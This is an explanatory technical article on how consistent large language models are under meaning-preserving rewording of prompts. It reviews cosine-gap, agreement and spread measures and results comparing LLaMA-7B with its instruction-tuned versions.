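# Consistency of large language models when only the wording of the input changes: three ways to measure it, and whether instruction tuning improves it

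## What does it mean for a language model to be consistent?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Consistency is the degree to which its behaviour stays the same when its input changes in form but not in meaning. A model that answers "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Sydney" to "Which city is Australia's capital?" is inconsistent on that question. The opposite of consistency is prompt sensitivity, the degree to which behaviour changes when only the form of the prompt changes. People word the same request in many ways, so an inconsistent model gives them answers that depend partly on how they happened to phrase the request. Inconsistency also makes evaluation less reliable, because a test usually words each question in only one way.

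Most models that the public uses have been instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) examined whether this training affects consistency, and later studies have given conflicting answers.

### From next-token prediction to chat models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The starting text is called the prompt, and it may contain a question, an instruction, worked examples, or all of these.

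A language model has a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, called the token's hidden state. Each layer adds to this vector, partly using information from earlier tokens. The model then computes the next-token probabilities from the last token's hidden state at the final layer. Two prompts with the same meaning will almost never produce identical hidden states, but they may produce similar ones, so some researchers look for consistency inside the model as well as in its answers.

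Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model. A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering. Given a quiz question, it may well produce a second quiz question, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning changes this. As Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, describe it, developers train the model on many different instructions so that it can also carry out tasks it had no training on. In the supervised form, they collect a dataset $D$ of requests $x$ and good responses $y$, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make those responses more probable:

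$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Preference training usually comes after that. Here the model writes its own response $\hat{y}$, and a reward function gives it a score that reflects what people or a judge model prefer. Developers adjust the parameters to raise the expected score:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\text{reward}(x,\hat{y})\right]$$

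"Chat" models have usually had both kinds of training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) set out the formulas for both in *Position* and point out that each scores one input at a time. Neither has a term that compares the responses to different wordings. Either kind of training might still make a model more consistent, but only as a by-product, and only if the training data covers enough of the ways people phrase things.

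### Changes that should make no difference

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) define a model as consistent if its behaviour stays the same when its input changes but the input's meaning does not. Pres and colleagues write the same idea as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, where $f$ is the model and $g$ is the change to the input. Whether a model meets this definition depends on which changes count as $g$. Researchers mostly test four kinds of meaning-preserving change, shown here on a single question.

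| Kind of change | The question |
|---|---|
| None (original) | Question: What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra |
| Paraphrase | Question: Which city is Australia's capital? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra |
| Format | QUESTION - What is the capital of Australia? [I] Sydney [II] Canberra |
| Typing error | Question: What is the captial of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra |
| Option order | Question: What is the capital of Australia? (A) Canberra (B) Sydney |

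A paraphrase can reword the question itself or only the instruction around it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) studies models that grade other texts, and rewords only the instruction. For example, it changes "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" and leaves the statement being graded unchanged.

Format covers everything that a person would barely notice. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues divide a prompt's format into a descriptor such as "Passage", its capitalisation, the separator after it, the spacing between fields, and the style of the option labels. They vary all of these except the descriptor's wording. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) uses typing errors and replaces single words with synonyms.

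Comparing answer letters can give the wrong result when the options are reordered. If the two cities swap places, the correct letter changes from B to A, but the correct city stays the same. A model that picks A both times would be scored as consistent, even though it chose a different city each time.

Some authors define consistency more broadly. The overview *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) also includes avoiding contradictions, so a model that affirms both a statement and its negation is inconsistent. This is a reasonable requirement, but it differs from consistency under rewording, because negating a sentence changes its meaning and should therefore change the answer.

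### Consistent does not mean correct or repeatable

A model can be consistently wrong. Elazar and colleagues tested models on facts such as which network first aired a television series, using several wordings for each fact. They compared the models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. The baseline is 100% consistent and right 23.1% of the time. BERT-large, a language model from 2018, was right 48.1% of the time but only 61.1% consistent. The consistency score that Bellibatlu and colleagues use also does not measure correctness, by design. A grading model that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings for every item gets the full 1.0.

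Two sets of answers can be equally accurate and still never agree. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of two models that each score 50% but have no answers in common. The same can happen when one model answers two wordings of the same questions.

A highly accurate model, though, must also be fairly consistent. Suppose that each question has one right answer and that a model gets a share $a$ of them right under each of two wordings. Then it must get at least $2a - 1$ of them right under both, and on those questions its answers agree. Agreement therefore cannot fall below 90% at 95% accuracy, but it can fall to zero at 50% accuracy. So if instruction tuning makes a model more accurate, its minimum possible consistency may rise for that reason alone, and readers need a study to report accuracy alongside consistency.

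A model can give different answers even when the wording stays the same, because chat software often draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. If a model gives one answer with 60% probability and another with 40%, two responses to the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) uses a single definition of consistency for both repeated and reworded prompts, which makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

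There are two common ways to separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the randomness of sampling. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them, deterministic decoding, in which the software takes the most probable token every time. Any change in the answer should then come from the change in the prompt. However, this method detects a shift in probability only if it changes which token is most probable. With two possible answers, a drop in one answer's probability from 51% to 49% changes the result, but a much larger drop from 95% to 55% does not.

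Bellibatlu and colleagues instead run each prompt twice, measure how often the two answers agree, and subtract that rate from the rate of agreement across wordings. This works only if the model is fairly repeatable. If its answers to the identical prompt often differ, rewording can lower agreement only a little further, so the model can look stable under rewording when it is merely noisy. They therefore do not interpret results where agreement on the identical prompt is below 0.90.

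### Who decides that two inputs mean the same?

All of this assumes that the two inputs have the same meaning, but there is no agreed standard for judging that. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) collects definitions of paraphrase that range from having "the same meaning" to merely appearing in similar contexts. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, explain that logicians require strict equivalence while linguists accept approximate equivalence. Under the approximate standard, saying that buses "seat" 40 students is a paraphrase of saying that they "cram in" 40 students.

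Bhagat and Hovy even count "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" as paraphrases. A model that answered questions about those two sentences identically would be making a mistake. Two annotators who judged examples of this broad kind reached a kappa of 0.66, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

The datasets that Fierro, Li and Søgaard used for their vector comparison show how far practice varies, even within one study:

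- ParaRel is the set of factual wordings by Elazar and colleagues. Experts wrote or selected the wordings and argued over them until they agreed. Graduate students later confirmed 95.5% of a sample as paraphrases.
- MRPC is a set of 5,801 sentence pairs from news stories, which Dolan and Brockett (2005) describe in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*. Two people judged each pair and a third settled disputes. The two agreed 84% of the time. Dolan and Brockett loosened the standard on purpose, because a strict one would have left them with pairs that were nearly identical word for word.
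- TaPaCo is an automatic collection. Scherrer (2020), in *TaPaCo*, treats two sentences as paraphrases if a chain of translations connects them. "He is tired" and "She is tired" can thus end up together, by way of a language such as Finnish that has one pronoun for both. Scherrer checked 200 pairs in each of three languages and found more than half of them correct in every case. Most of the rest were trivial variants or had lost a grammatical distinction of this sort.

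Researchers can avoid some of the trouble when they vary only the format. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar by hand that defines which formats are equivalent, and they kept the descriptor words the same so that the meaning would not change.

Recent studies often use language models to write and check paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini for both tasks, and keep a pair only if a separate model trained to recognise entailment also finds that each version follows from the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that the two questions were the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. A model that checks its own paraphrases may miss its own mistakes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a procedure that uses different models for writing and checking, with newer models as judges.

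Even a separate judge can be too lenient. In *SPARTA* (2025), a study of adversarial rewording, model judges often accepted paraphrases so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had three human annotators rate whether pairs of prompts call for the same task, a narrower question than whether they mean the same thing, and reported a kappa of 0.78.

If two inputs are wrongly treated as having the same meaning, a model that rightly answers them differently is counted as inconsistent, so these mistakes do not average out. Bellibatlu and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their benchmark, since withdrawn. One instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no, and measured disagreement went up for every model they tested. Comparing a base model with its tuned version uses the same pairs for both, but faulty pairs may not affect both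 equally, since the model that responds more precisely to a difference in meaning loses more points on them.

### The comparison of LLaMA with ten tuned versions

Fierro, Li and Søgaard expected instruction tuning to make models more consistent because instruction datasets contain many wordings of the same request, all with the same expected behaviour. A model trained on them might learn to treat those wordings alike. This expectation was not obvious, because other researchers had argued that instruction tuning mostly teaches a model to talk in the style of an assistant.

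They compared LLaMA-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, with ten instruction-tuned versions of it. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) had trained these versions for *How Far Can Camels Go?*, each on a different dataset.

| Origin of the data | Datasets (number of examples) |
|---|---|
| People wrote it from scratch | Dolly (15,011), Open Assistant 1 (34,795) |
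| Existing language-processing datasets, with instructions or templates that people wrote | SuperNI (96,913), Flan V2 (100,000), CoT (100,000) |
| Language models generated it | Unnatural Instructions (68,478), Alpaca (52,002), GPT4-Alpaca (52,002), Baize (210,311) |
| Users' prompts with responses from models | ShareGPT (168,864) |

Fierro and colleagues chose this set over other tuned versions of LLaMA because the training and formatting were the same for all its models. Wang and colleagues converted every dataset to one chat-style layout, with markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. They computed the training loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the models learned to produce only the responses.

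The ten versions therefore differ in little besides their data, which is a strength of the design. But the datasets differ from one another in several ways at once. For example, ShareGPT's responses are on average about fifteen times as long as those in Unnatural Instructions, so a difference between two tuned models cannot be traced to one property of the data. Because the ten models share one base model and one training recipe, they are not ten independent tests of instruction tuning in general.

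As a check, Fierro and colleagues added two pairs from other model families: T5-XL with FlanT5-XL, both from Google, and Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct, both from the Technology Innovation Institute. They measured consistency in the models' hidden states, in their answers without training on the task, and in their predictions after fine-tuning for a task.

The choice of models limits how far the results generalize. LLaMA-7B, Falcon-7B and T5-XL are all small. The first two date from 2023 and T5-XL is older, so all three are several generations behind the models in use at the end of 2026. The ten LLaMA versions had only supervised instruction tuning, so preference training could have influenced them only indirectly, through datasets containing responses from preference-trained models such as ChatGPT. Fierro and colleagues also warn that the effect depends on the instruction data and that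 their findings may not extend to every tuned model.

A more awkward problem, which Fierro and colleagues list among their limitations, is that the base and tuned models received different prompts. To complete a factual sentence, the base model got the unfinished sentence either alone or after an opening such as "Everyone knows that". The tuned models got it in their chat layout, with a request such as "Please finish the sentence." Fierro and colleagues wanted to give each model the kind of input it was trained on, since LLaMA does not follow instructions and would probably have done worse with them. This is sensible, because identical prompts would have put one group at a disadvantage. They also averaged over three prompts per model, which reduces the weight of any single one. But they were measuring sensitivity to prompts, so a gap between LLaMA and its tuned versions could come from the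 tuning, the prompts, or both.

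## How is consistency measured in a model's vector space?

If a model treats two wordings as equivalent, it should compute similar hidden states for them. Fierro and colleagues tested this with the cosine gap, which is the average similarity between the vectors of paraphrases minus the average for non-paraphrases. They take a larger gap to mean the model separates sentences more clearly by meaning.

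### Calculating the cosine gap

The first step is to choose one of the model's hidden states to represent the whole sentence. Fierro and colleagues chose the last token's hidden state at the final layer. In LLaMA, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence.

They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

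$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a set $p$ of $M$ paraphrases with vectors $s_1,\dots,s_M$, the average similarity over all pairs is

$$\text{sim}(p)=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(s_i,s_j)$$

The cosine gap is the average of this over $N$ paraphrase sets, minus the average similarity of $K$ pairs of non-paraphrases $(u_k,v_k)$:

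$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{sim}(p_n)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(u_k,v_k)$$

Suppose one paraphrase set has two sentences with a similarity of 0.90, and another has three sentences whose pairs have similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, which average 0.70. Each set counts equally, so the paraphrase average is 0.80. If the non-paraphrases average 0.50, the gap is 0.30.

The paper's printed formula for a single set divides by $M$ instead of $M(M-1)$. This makes no difference for a set of two sentences. For the set of three, the sum counts each pair twice and comes to 4.2, and dividing by 3 gives 1.4, which is impossible for an average cosine. This is almost certainly a misprint and not an error in the results, because the printed formula would at least double the paraphrase average for any set of three or more, and some of the gaps in the paper are smaller than 0.01.

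The paper also calls the quantity "cosine distance", which usually means 1 minus the similarity, but it treats the numbers as similarities in both its formulas and its conclusions. If they were distances, a positive gap would mean that paraphrases lie farther apart than non-paraphrases.

### Why subtract the non-paraphrases?

A model that mapped every text to the same vector would score a perfect 1 on paraphrase similarity but have a cosine gap of 0, because its vectors would not distinguish any two texts. Some real vectors come close to this. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that compresses the text it has read into a running state. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average similarity of 0.9999.

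Milder crowding of vectors is common, and its extent depends on the model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average similarity between different prompts of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 for a Pythia model. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the similarity between unrelated questions was above 0.90 in several Qwen models. A similarity of 0.85 between paraphrases would therefore be high for the Llama model, but lower than the similarity between unrelated questions in some Qwen models. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) corrected for this problem in word vectors by subtracting the average similarity of randomly chosen words.

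Subtracting the average similarity of non-paraphrases corrects for the starting level but not for the scale. If non-paraphrases average 0.99, the gap cannot exceed 0.01, however well the model separates meanings. The gap can also grow simply because all the vectors spread out. Suppose a base model averages 0.95 for paraphrases and 0.90 for non-paraphrases, and its tuned version averages 0.90 and 0.80. The gap doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, even though the paraphrases have moved apart.

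*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* also divides by 1 minus the average for unrelated texts. In the example above, this gives 0.5 for both models, so the apparent improvement disappears. The correction needs both averages, but Fierro and colleagues' results table contains only the difference between them. They write that tuning brings similar texts closer together and moves different texts farther apart. A larger difference is compatible with that claim but does not establish either part of it.

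### The gap in LLaMA and its tuned versions

Fierro and colleagues measured the gap on MRPC, TaPaCo and ParaRel, which differ greatly in difficulty because of how their non-paraphrases were chosen. For MRPC they used pairs that human judges had considered similar but not equivalent, so a model had to separate sentences that look alike. For TaPaCo and ParaRel they drew the non-paraphrases at random, which made the task easier because two random sentences rarely have much in common. The ParaRel inputs were factual sentences without their answers, such as "Marie Curie was born in".

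The table shows the gaps, averaged over three prompts and sorted by the result on TaPaCo.

| Model | MRPC | TaPaCo | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | 0.045 | 0.308 | 0.629 |
| Flan V2 | 0.035 | 0.250 | 0.603 |
| CoT | 0.035 | 0.235 | 0.615 |
| Baize | 0.028 | 0.233 | 0.583 |
| Alpaca | 0.032 | 0.226 | 0.591 |
| Dolly | 0.038 | 0.198 | 0.604 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 0.032 | 0.186 | 0.592 |
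| Open Assistant 1 | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.553 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 0.020 | 0.140 | 0.585 |
| **LLaMA-7B (base model)** | **0.010** | **0.140** | **0.474** |
| ShareGPT | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.513 |

All ten tuned versions of LLaMA have a larger gap than the base model on MRPC and ParaRel, but only eight do on TaPaCo, where GPT4-Alpaca's gap equals the base model's and ShareGPT's is smaller. The paper's text states that the tuned models have larger gaps on every dataset and doesn't mention these two exceptions.

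The gap depends heavily on the instruction data. SuperNI gives the largest gap on all three datasets, and ShareGPT gives the smallest of any tuned version. On TaPaCo, the gaps for these two differ by 0.200, more than the 0.168 difference between SuperNI and the base model. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same number of examples and come from the same procedure, with different models generating the text, but their gaps on TaPaCo are 0.226 and 0.140.

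MRPC is the hardest of the three tests, and all ten tuned versions do better on it than LLaMA. But the improvements are small and the table gives no margin of error, so it is unclear whether ShareGPT's 0.014 is a real improvement over LLaMA's 0.010.

The two pairs from other model families point the same way, on a much smaller scale:

| Model | MRPC | TaPaCo | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL (base model) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 | 0.0037 |
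| FlanT5-XL | 0.00090 | 0.0058 | 0.0150 |
| Falcon-7B (base model) | 0.00070 | 0.0059 | 0.0173 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.00120 | 0.0123 | 0.0269 |

The tuned model has the larger gap in all six comparisons. FlanT5-XL's gaps are about four to seven times those of T5-XL, and Falcon-7B-Instruct's are about one and a half to two times those of Falcon-7B. But T5-XL's gap on ParaRel is less than a hundredth of LLaMA's. This may be because T5-XL's vectors are all close together, so the difference doesn't show that T5-XL is a hundred times worse at recognising paraphrases.

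A few dominant dimensions may cause such crowding. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in the most crowded layers of four older models, including BERT and GPT-2, one to three of the vectors' 768 dimensions contributed most of the average cosine similarity. If something similar happens in T5 and Falcon, a large component shared by all the vectors would push every cosine into a narrow range near 1.

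A common remedy is to subtract the average vector from every vector before computing cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does this because random pairs had a similarity of at least 0.74 at every layer of CodeLlama and at least 0.84 at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder. Doing the same for T5 and Falcon would show whether the differences between their base and tuned models are as small as they look.

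### Does the choice of layer matter?

Measuring meaning at the final layer is debatable, because the model uses the last token's hidden state there to predict the next token. The likely next token can differ between sentences with the same meaning and be the same for unrelated sentences.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured paraphrase similarity at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They had ChatGPT paraphrase about 2,000 short English sentences, then checked whether each sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals was still near it among the paraphrases. The score is 0 for unrelated sets of sentences and 1 if every sentence keeps its nearest neighbour. It depends only on the order of the distances, so moving all the vectors closer together does not change it.

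Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and lower again in the last. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the early layers process the surface of the text, where paraphrases differ, and that the central layers combine the words into a meaning. The last layer prepares the output. They found broadly the same pattern in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B. This suggests that measuring only at the final layer misses the layers where paraphrases are most alike.

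A stricter test gives a different result for the middle layers. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but has a different meaning. For "A white cat sits beside a black dog", a distractor might be "A black cat sits beside a white dog". A model passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's. With averaged token vectors, success often dipped around the middle of the network, and only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably.

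These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests and models differ. Acevedo and colleagues included no deliberate look-alikes among their sentences, so a layer could do well on their test and still place a distractor closer than a paraphrase. They also found that similarity peaked earlier in Gemma3-12B than in DeepSeek-V3 and then dipped, and Gemma 3 is one of the two families in which Rizwan and colleagues compared base and tuned models. No single layer is best for every model and test, so a study that reports all layers is more informative.

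The layer also affects how much difference instruction tuning appears to make. Rizwan and colleagues found that base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 performed about equally up to the middle of the network, after which the tuned versions improved faster. Fierro and colleagues found a similar pattern in the cosine gap on ParaRel. In layers 3 to 8, LLaMA's gap was about the same as that of the tuned versions on average, and with one prompt it was larger. So the tuned models' advantage seems to arise in the later layers, and a measurement taken early in the network might not have shown it.

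Even within one layer, the result depends on which part of the vector is compared. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) divides hidden states into a small part close to the model's next-token prediction and a much larger remainder. About 70% of the way through the network, prompts from the same semantic group were closer together in the small part than prompts from different groups. In the remainder, they were farther apart than prompts from different groups in 27 of 30 combinations of tuned model and prompt set. A cosine over the whole vector mixes the two parts. Guda also found that instruction tuning sharpens the organisation of the small part, which fits the larger gaps in tuned models.

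### Last token or average?

Researchers can also average the vectors of all the tokens instead of using only the last token's vector. Rizwan and colleagues found that averages were generally better at telling paraphrases from distractors. The advantage was clear on the CounterFact dataset, where the distractor mostly changes a name, and smaller on SugarCrepe++, where it changes an object, a property or a relation. Acevedo and colleagues saw similar patterns with last-token vectors, but the signal was weaker. Averaging can also reduce crowding. In the Mamba example, the average similarity of the ten unrelated sentences fell from 0.9999 to 0.453 when *Lost in State Space* used averaged token outputs instead of the final state.

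Because Fierro and colleagues prompted the base and tuned models differently, the two groups also had different kinds of last token. The base model's prompts mostly ended with the sentence itself, while the tuned models' prompts ended with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same for every sentence. This may put the base model at a disadvantage on ParaRel, because the last token's vector partly reflects the word it belongs to, and paraphrases such as "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie is originally from" end in different words. A shared marker removes that difference between paraphrases, but it also makes non-paraphrases more alike, so its overall effect on the gap is uncertain.

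The instructions in the prompt may also matter. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts with different instructions, such as asking about a story's topic or its emotion. The last token's hidden state changed very little in the early layers and most near the end of the network, so a difference in prompts is likely to have the greatest effect at the final layer. Running the base and tuned models on identical prompts, and repeating the measurement with averaged vectors, would show how much of the larger gap comes from the tuning itself.

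### Shared meaning or shared words?

Paraphrases usually have words in common, so their vectors may be close for that reason alone. Suppose a program represents each sentence only by counting its words. "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie is originally from" share two of their five words, which gives a cosine of 0.4. "Lake Como lies within Lombardy" shares no words with either, which gives a cosine of 0. The gap between paraphrases and non-paraphrases is therefore 0.4, even though the program doesn't represent meaning. The large gaps on TaPaCo and ParaRel, where the non-paraphrases are random, may be largely due to shared words. MRPC is less affected because its non-paraphrases are similar sentences, and LLaMA's gap on it is only 0.010.

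The gap can even be negative when the wording and layout of a prompt change more than its content does. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) studied models that choose actions in text-based games. They presented each game situation in four ways, varying the order of the information, the use of tags and whether the text was ordinary prose. The table shows their results before they trained the models on the games. The last column is the first figure minus the second, which corresponds to a cosine gap.

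| Model | Same situation, different presentation | Different situations, same presentation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 0.376 | 0.992 | −0.616 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 0.469 | 0.998 | −0.529 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.995 | −0.443 |

The vectors cluster by presentation instead of by content. Both Flan-T5 models are instruction-tuned, so tuning had not prevented this. The test is harsh because two situations in the same game share much of their text, unlike two random sentences from TaPaCo. But it shows that the sign of the gap can depend on what counts as a non-paraphrase. Fierro and colleagues used the same prompt for both sentences in a pair, so their gap does not measure consistency under changes in presentation.

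Rizwan and colleagues also found that shared words remained a problem after instruction tuning. Tuned models did better than base models in the later layers, but on SugarCrepe++ both still often placed the distractor too close, even near the top of the network.

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, controlled for shared words more tightly. Deng used PAWS-X, a dataset of sentence pairs that have nearly the same words but only sometimes mean the same thing. A made-up example of a pair with different meanings is "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse". Deng selected pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had about the same word overlap, then computed the cosine between the last-token vectors of the two sentences in each pair.

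The score was the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty models scored between 0.52 and 0.63. They included three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Model size | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.529 | 0.563 |
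| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.556 | 0.571 |

The tuned model scores higher each time, which matches the results for LLaMA. But the differences are small for a test on a few hundred pairs, and every score is close to chance. Deng took these cosines from the layer that worked best on a different test, usually in the middle or later part of the network, so they are not directly comparable with gaps at the final layer.

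In Deng's other test, the model read both sentences in one prompt, and a simple classifier was trained on the last token's hidden state to tell whether they were paraphrases. On the same measure, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.941 and its tuned version 0.961. The models could evidently tell whether two sentences meant the same thing when they read them together, even though the cosine between the separate vectors barely reflected it. A small cosine gap is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise a paraphrase.

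## How is it measured in answers without task training?

Users see a model's answers, not its hidden states, so rewording a question and comparing the answers is a more direct test. Fierro and colleagues did this zero-shot, meaning that the models were given no worked examples and no training on the task. They used two measures. Top-1 agreement is the share of paraphrase pairs for which the model's most probable answer is the same. Spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across several wordings of the same prompt.

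### Top-1 agreement on ParaRel

ParaRel, a dataset by Elazar and colleagues, contains 328 wordings of 38 factual relations, such as the one between a product and its maker. Each relation has 2 to 20 wordings. A wording is a sentence with one slot for the subject and another for the answer, such as "[X] was born in [Y]" or "[X] is native to [Y]". The researchers fill in the subject from a database of facts, and the model supplies the answer.

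Only 31 of the relations count towards consistency, because only these have a single right answer for each subject. Greece, for example, borders several countries, so a model that answers "Albania" to one wording and "Bulgaria" to another has not contradicted itself. Elazar and colleagues also made the models choose from a fixed list of answers for each relation. Without the list, a model might complete "originally aired on" with "TV", which is good English but doesn't name a network. The list also makes agreement easier, because a model that guessed between two listed answers would agree with itself half the time. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) kept both restrictions in an improved version of ParaRel.

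A fact with $n$ wordings gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $a_i$ is the model's top answer to wording $i$, then

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_i=a_j}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a model answers Paris, Paris, Paris and Lyon to four wordings of a question about someone's birthplace. The four answers make six pairs. Only the three pairs of Paris answers match, so agreement is 3 out of 6, or 50%, even though only one answer differed from the rest. Two answers of Paris and two of Lyon would give 2 out of 6.

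The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. BERT-large wrongly gave Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different wordings, which counts as full agreement. For iCloud it gave Microsoft, Google and Sony, which counts as no agreement. Still, models tend to be more consistent on facts they can answer correctly. BERT-large's agreement was 65.2% on facts it got right under at least one wording, and 48.1% on the rest. It got only 29.5% of facts right under every wording.

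Top-1 agreement misses changes in probability that leave the same answer on top. Some later measures, such as the index in *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024), compare the probabilities directly.

### Spread and its use on MMLU

Sclar and colleagues proposed spread as a measure of how much a prompt's format affects accuracy. For equivalent prompts $p_1,\dots,p_n$,

$$\text{spread}=\max_i \text{accuracy}(p_i)-\min_i \text{accuracy}(p_i)$$

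One study tested ten randomly chosen prompt formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and with LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. In one task, classifying short passages by four types of stereotype, accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after the words "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without the colons. The prompts included worked examples, so the results are not zero-shot.

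Fierro and colleagues applied the measure zero-shot to MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They used three instructions. The first was "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by the subject. The second split nearly the same wording into two sentences, and the third began "Answer to the best of your abilities". They ran each instruction with three orders of the answer options and averaged the results over the orders.

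This averaging keeps the effect of option order out of the spread. Here is a made-up example, with accuracy in percent:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 40 | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| Instruction B | 41 | 44 | 47 | 44 |
| Instruction C | 42 | 44 | 46 | 44 |

The averages range from 43% to 44%, so the spread is 1 point, even though reordering the options changes accuracy by 4 to 6 points and the nine set-ups range from 40% to 47%. Fierro and colleagues may instead have calculated the spread within each order and averaged the three values, since their description fits either method. That would give 1.3 points here and would also leave out the effect of order.

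### Results for the base and tuned models

The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B and its ten tuned versions, sorted by accuracy on MMLU. Spread is in accuracy points, and the other figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU spread | ParaRel accuracy | ParaRel agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-7B (base model)** | **31.1** | **1.6** | **71.8** | **81.9** |
| Open Assistant 1 | 33.6 | 1.1 | 69.6 | 80.5 |
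| Dolly | 37.7 | 0.5 | 73.6 | 83.0 |
| Baize | 41.2 | 0.5 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| Alpaca | 42.1 | 0.4 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| CoT | 42.3 | 0.7 | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 42.6 | 0.3 | 73.2 | 84.5 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 43.7 | 0.7 | 72.2 | 84.8 |
| SuperNI | 44.3 | 0.2 | 72.7 | 84.1 |
| Flan V2 | 45.2 | 0.3 | 71.8 | 82.3 |
| ShareGPT | 45.3 | 0.3 | 72.0 | 83.8 |

Spread fell in all ten tuned models, from 1.6 points to between 0.2 and 1.1. The ParaRel results are less clear. LLaMA's agreement was 81.9%, and the tuned models ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%. Fierro and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 1.4 points, and six of the ten tuned models improve on LLaMA by more than that. In the text, they describe Open Assistant 1, CoT and Flan V2 as similar to LLaMA, but Dolly's gain of 1.1 points is also below the threshold.

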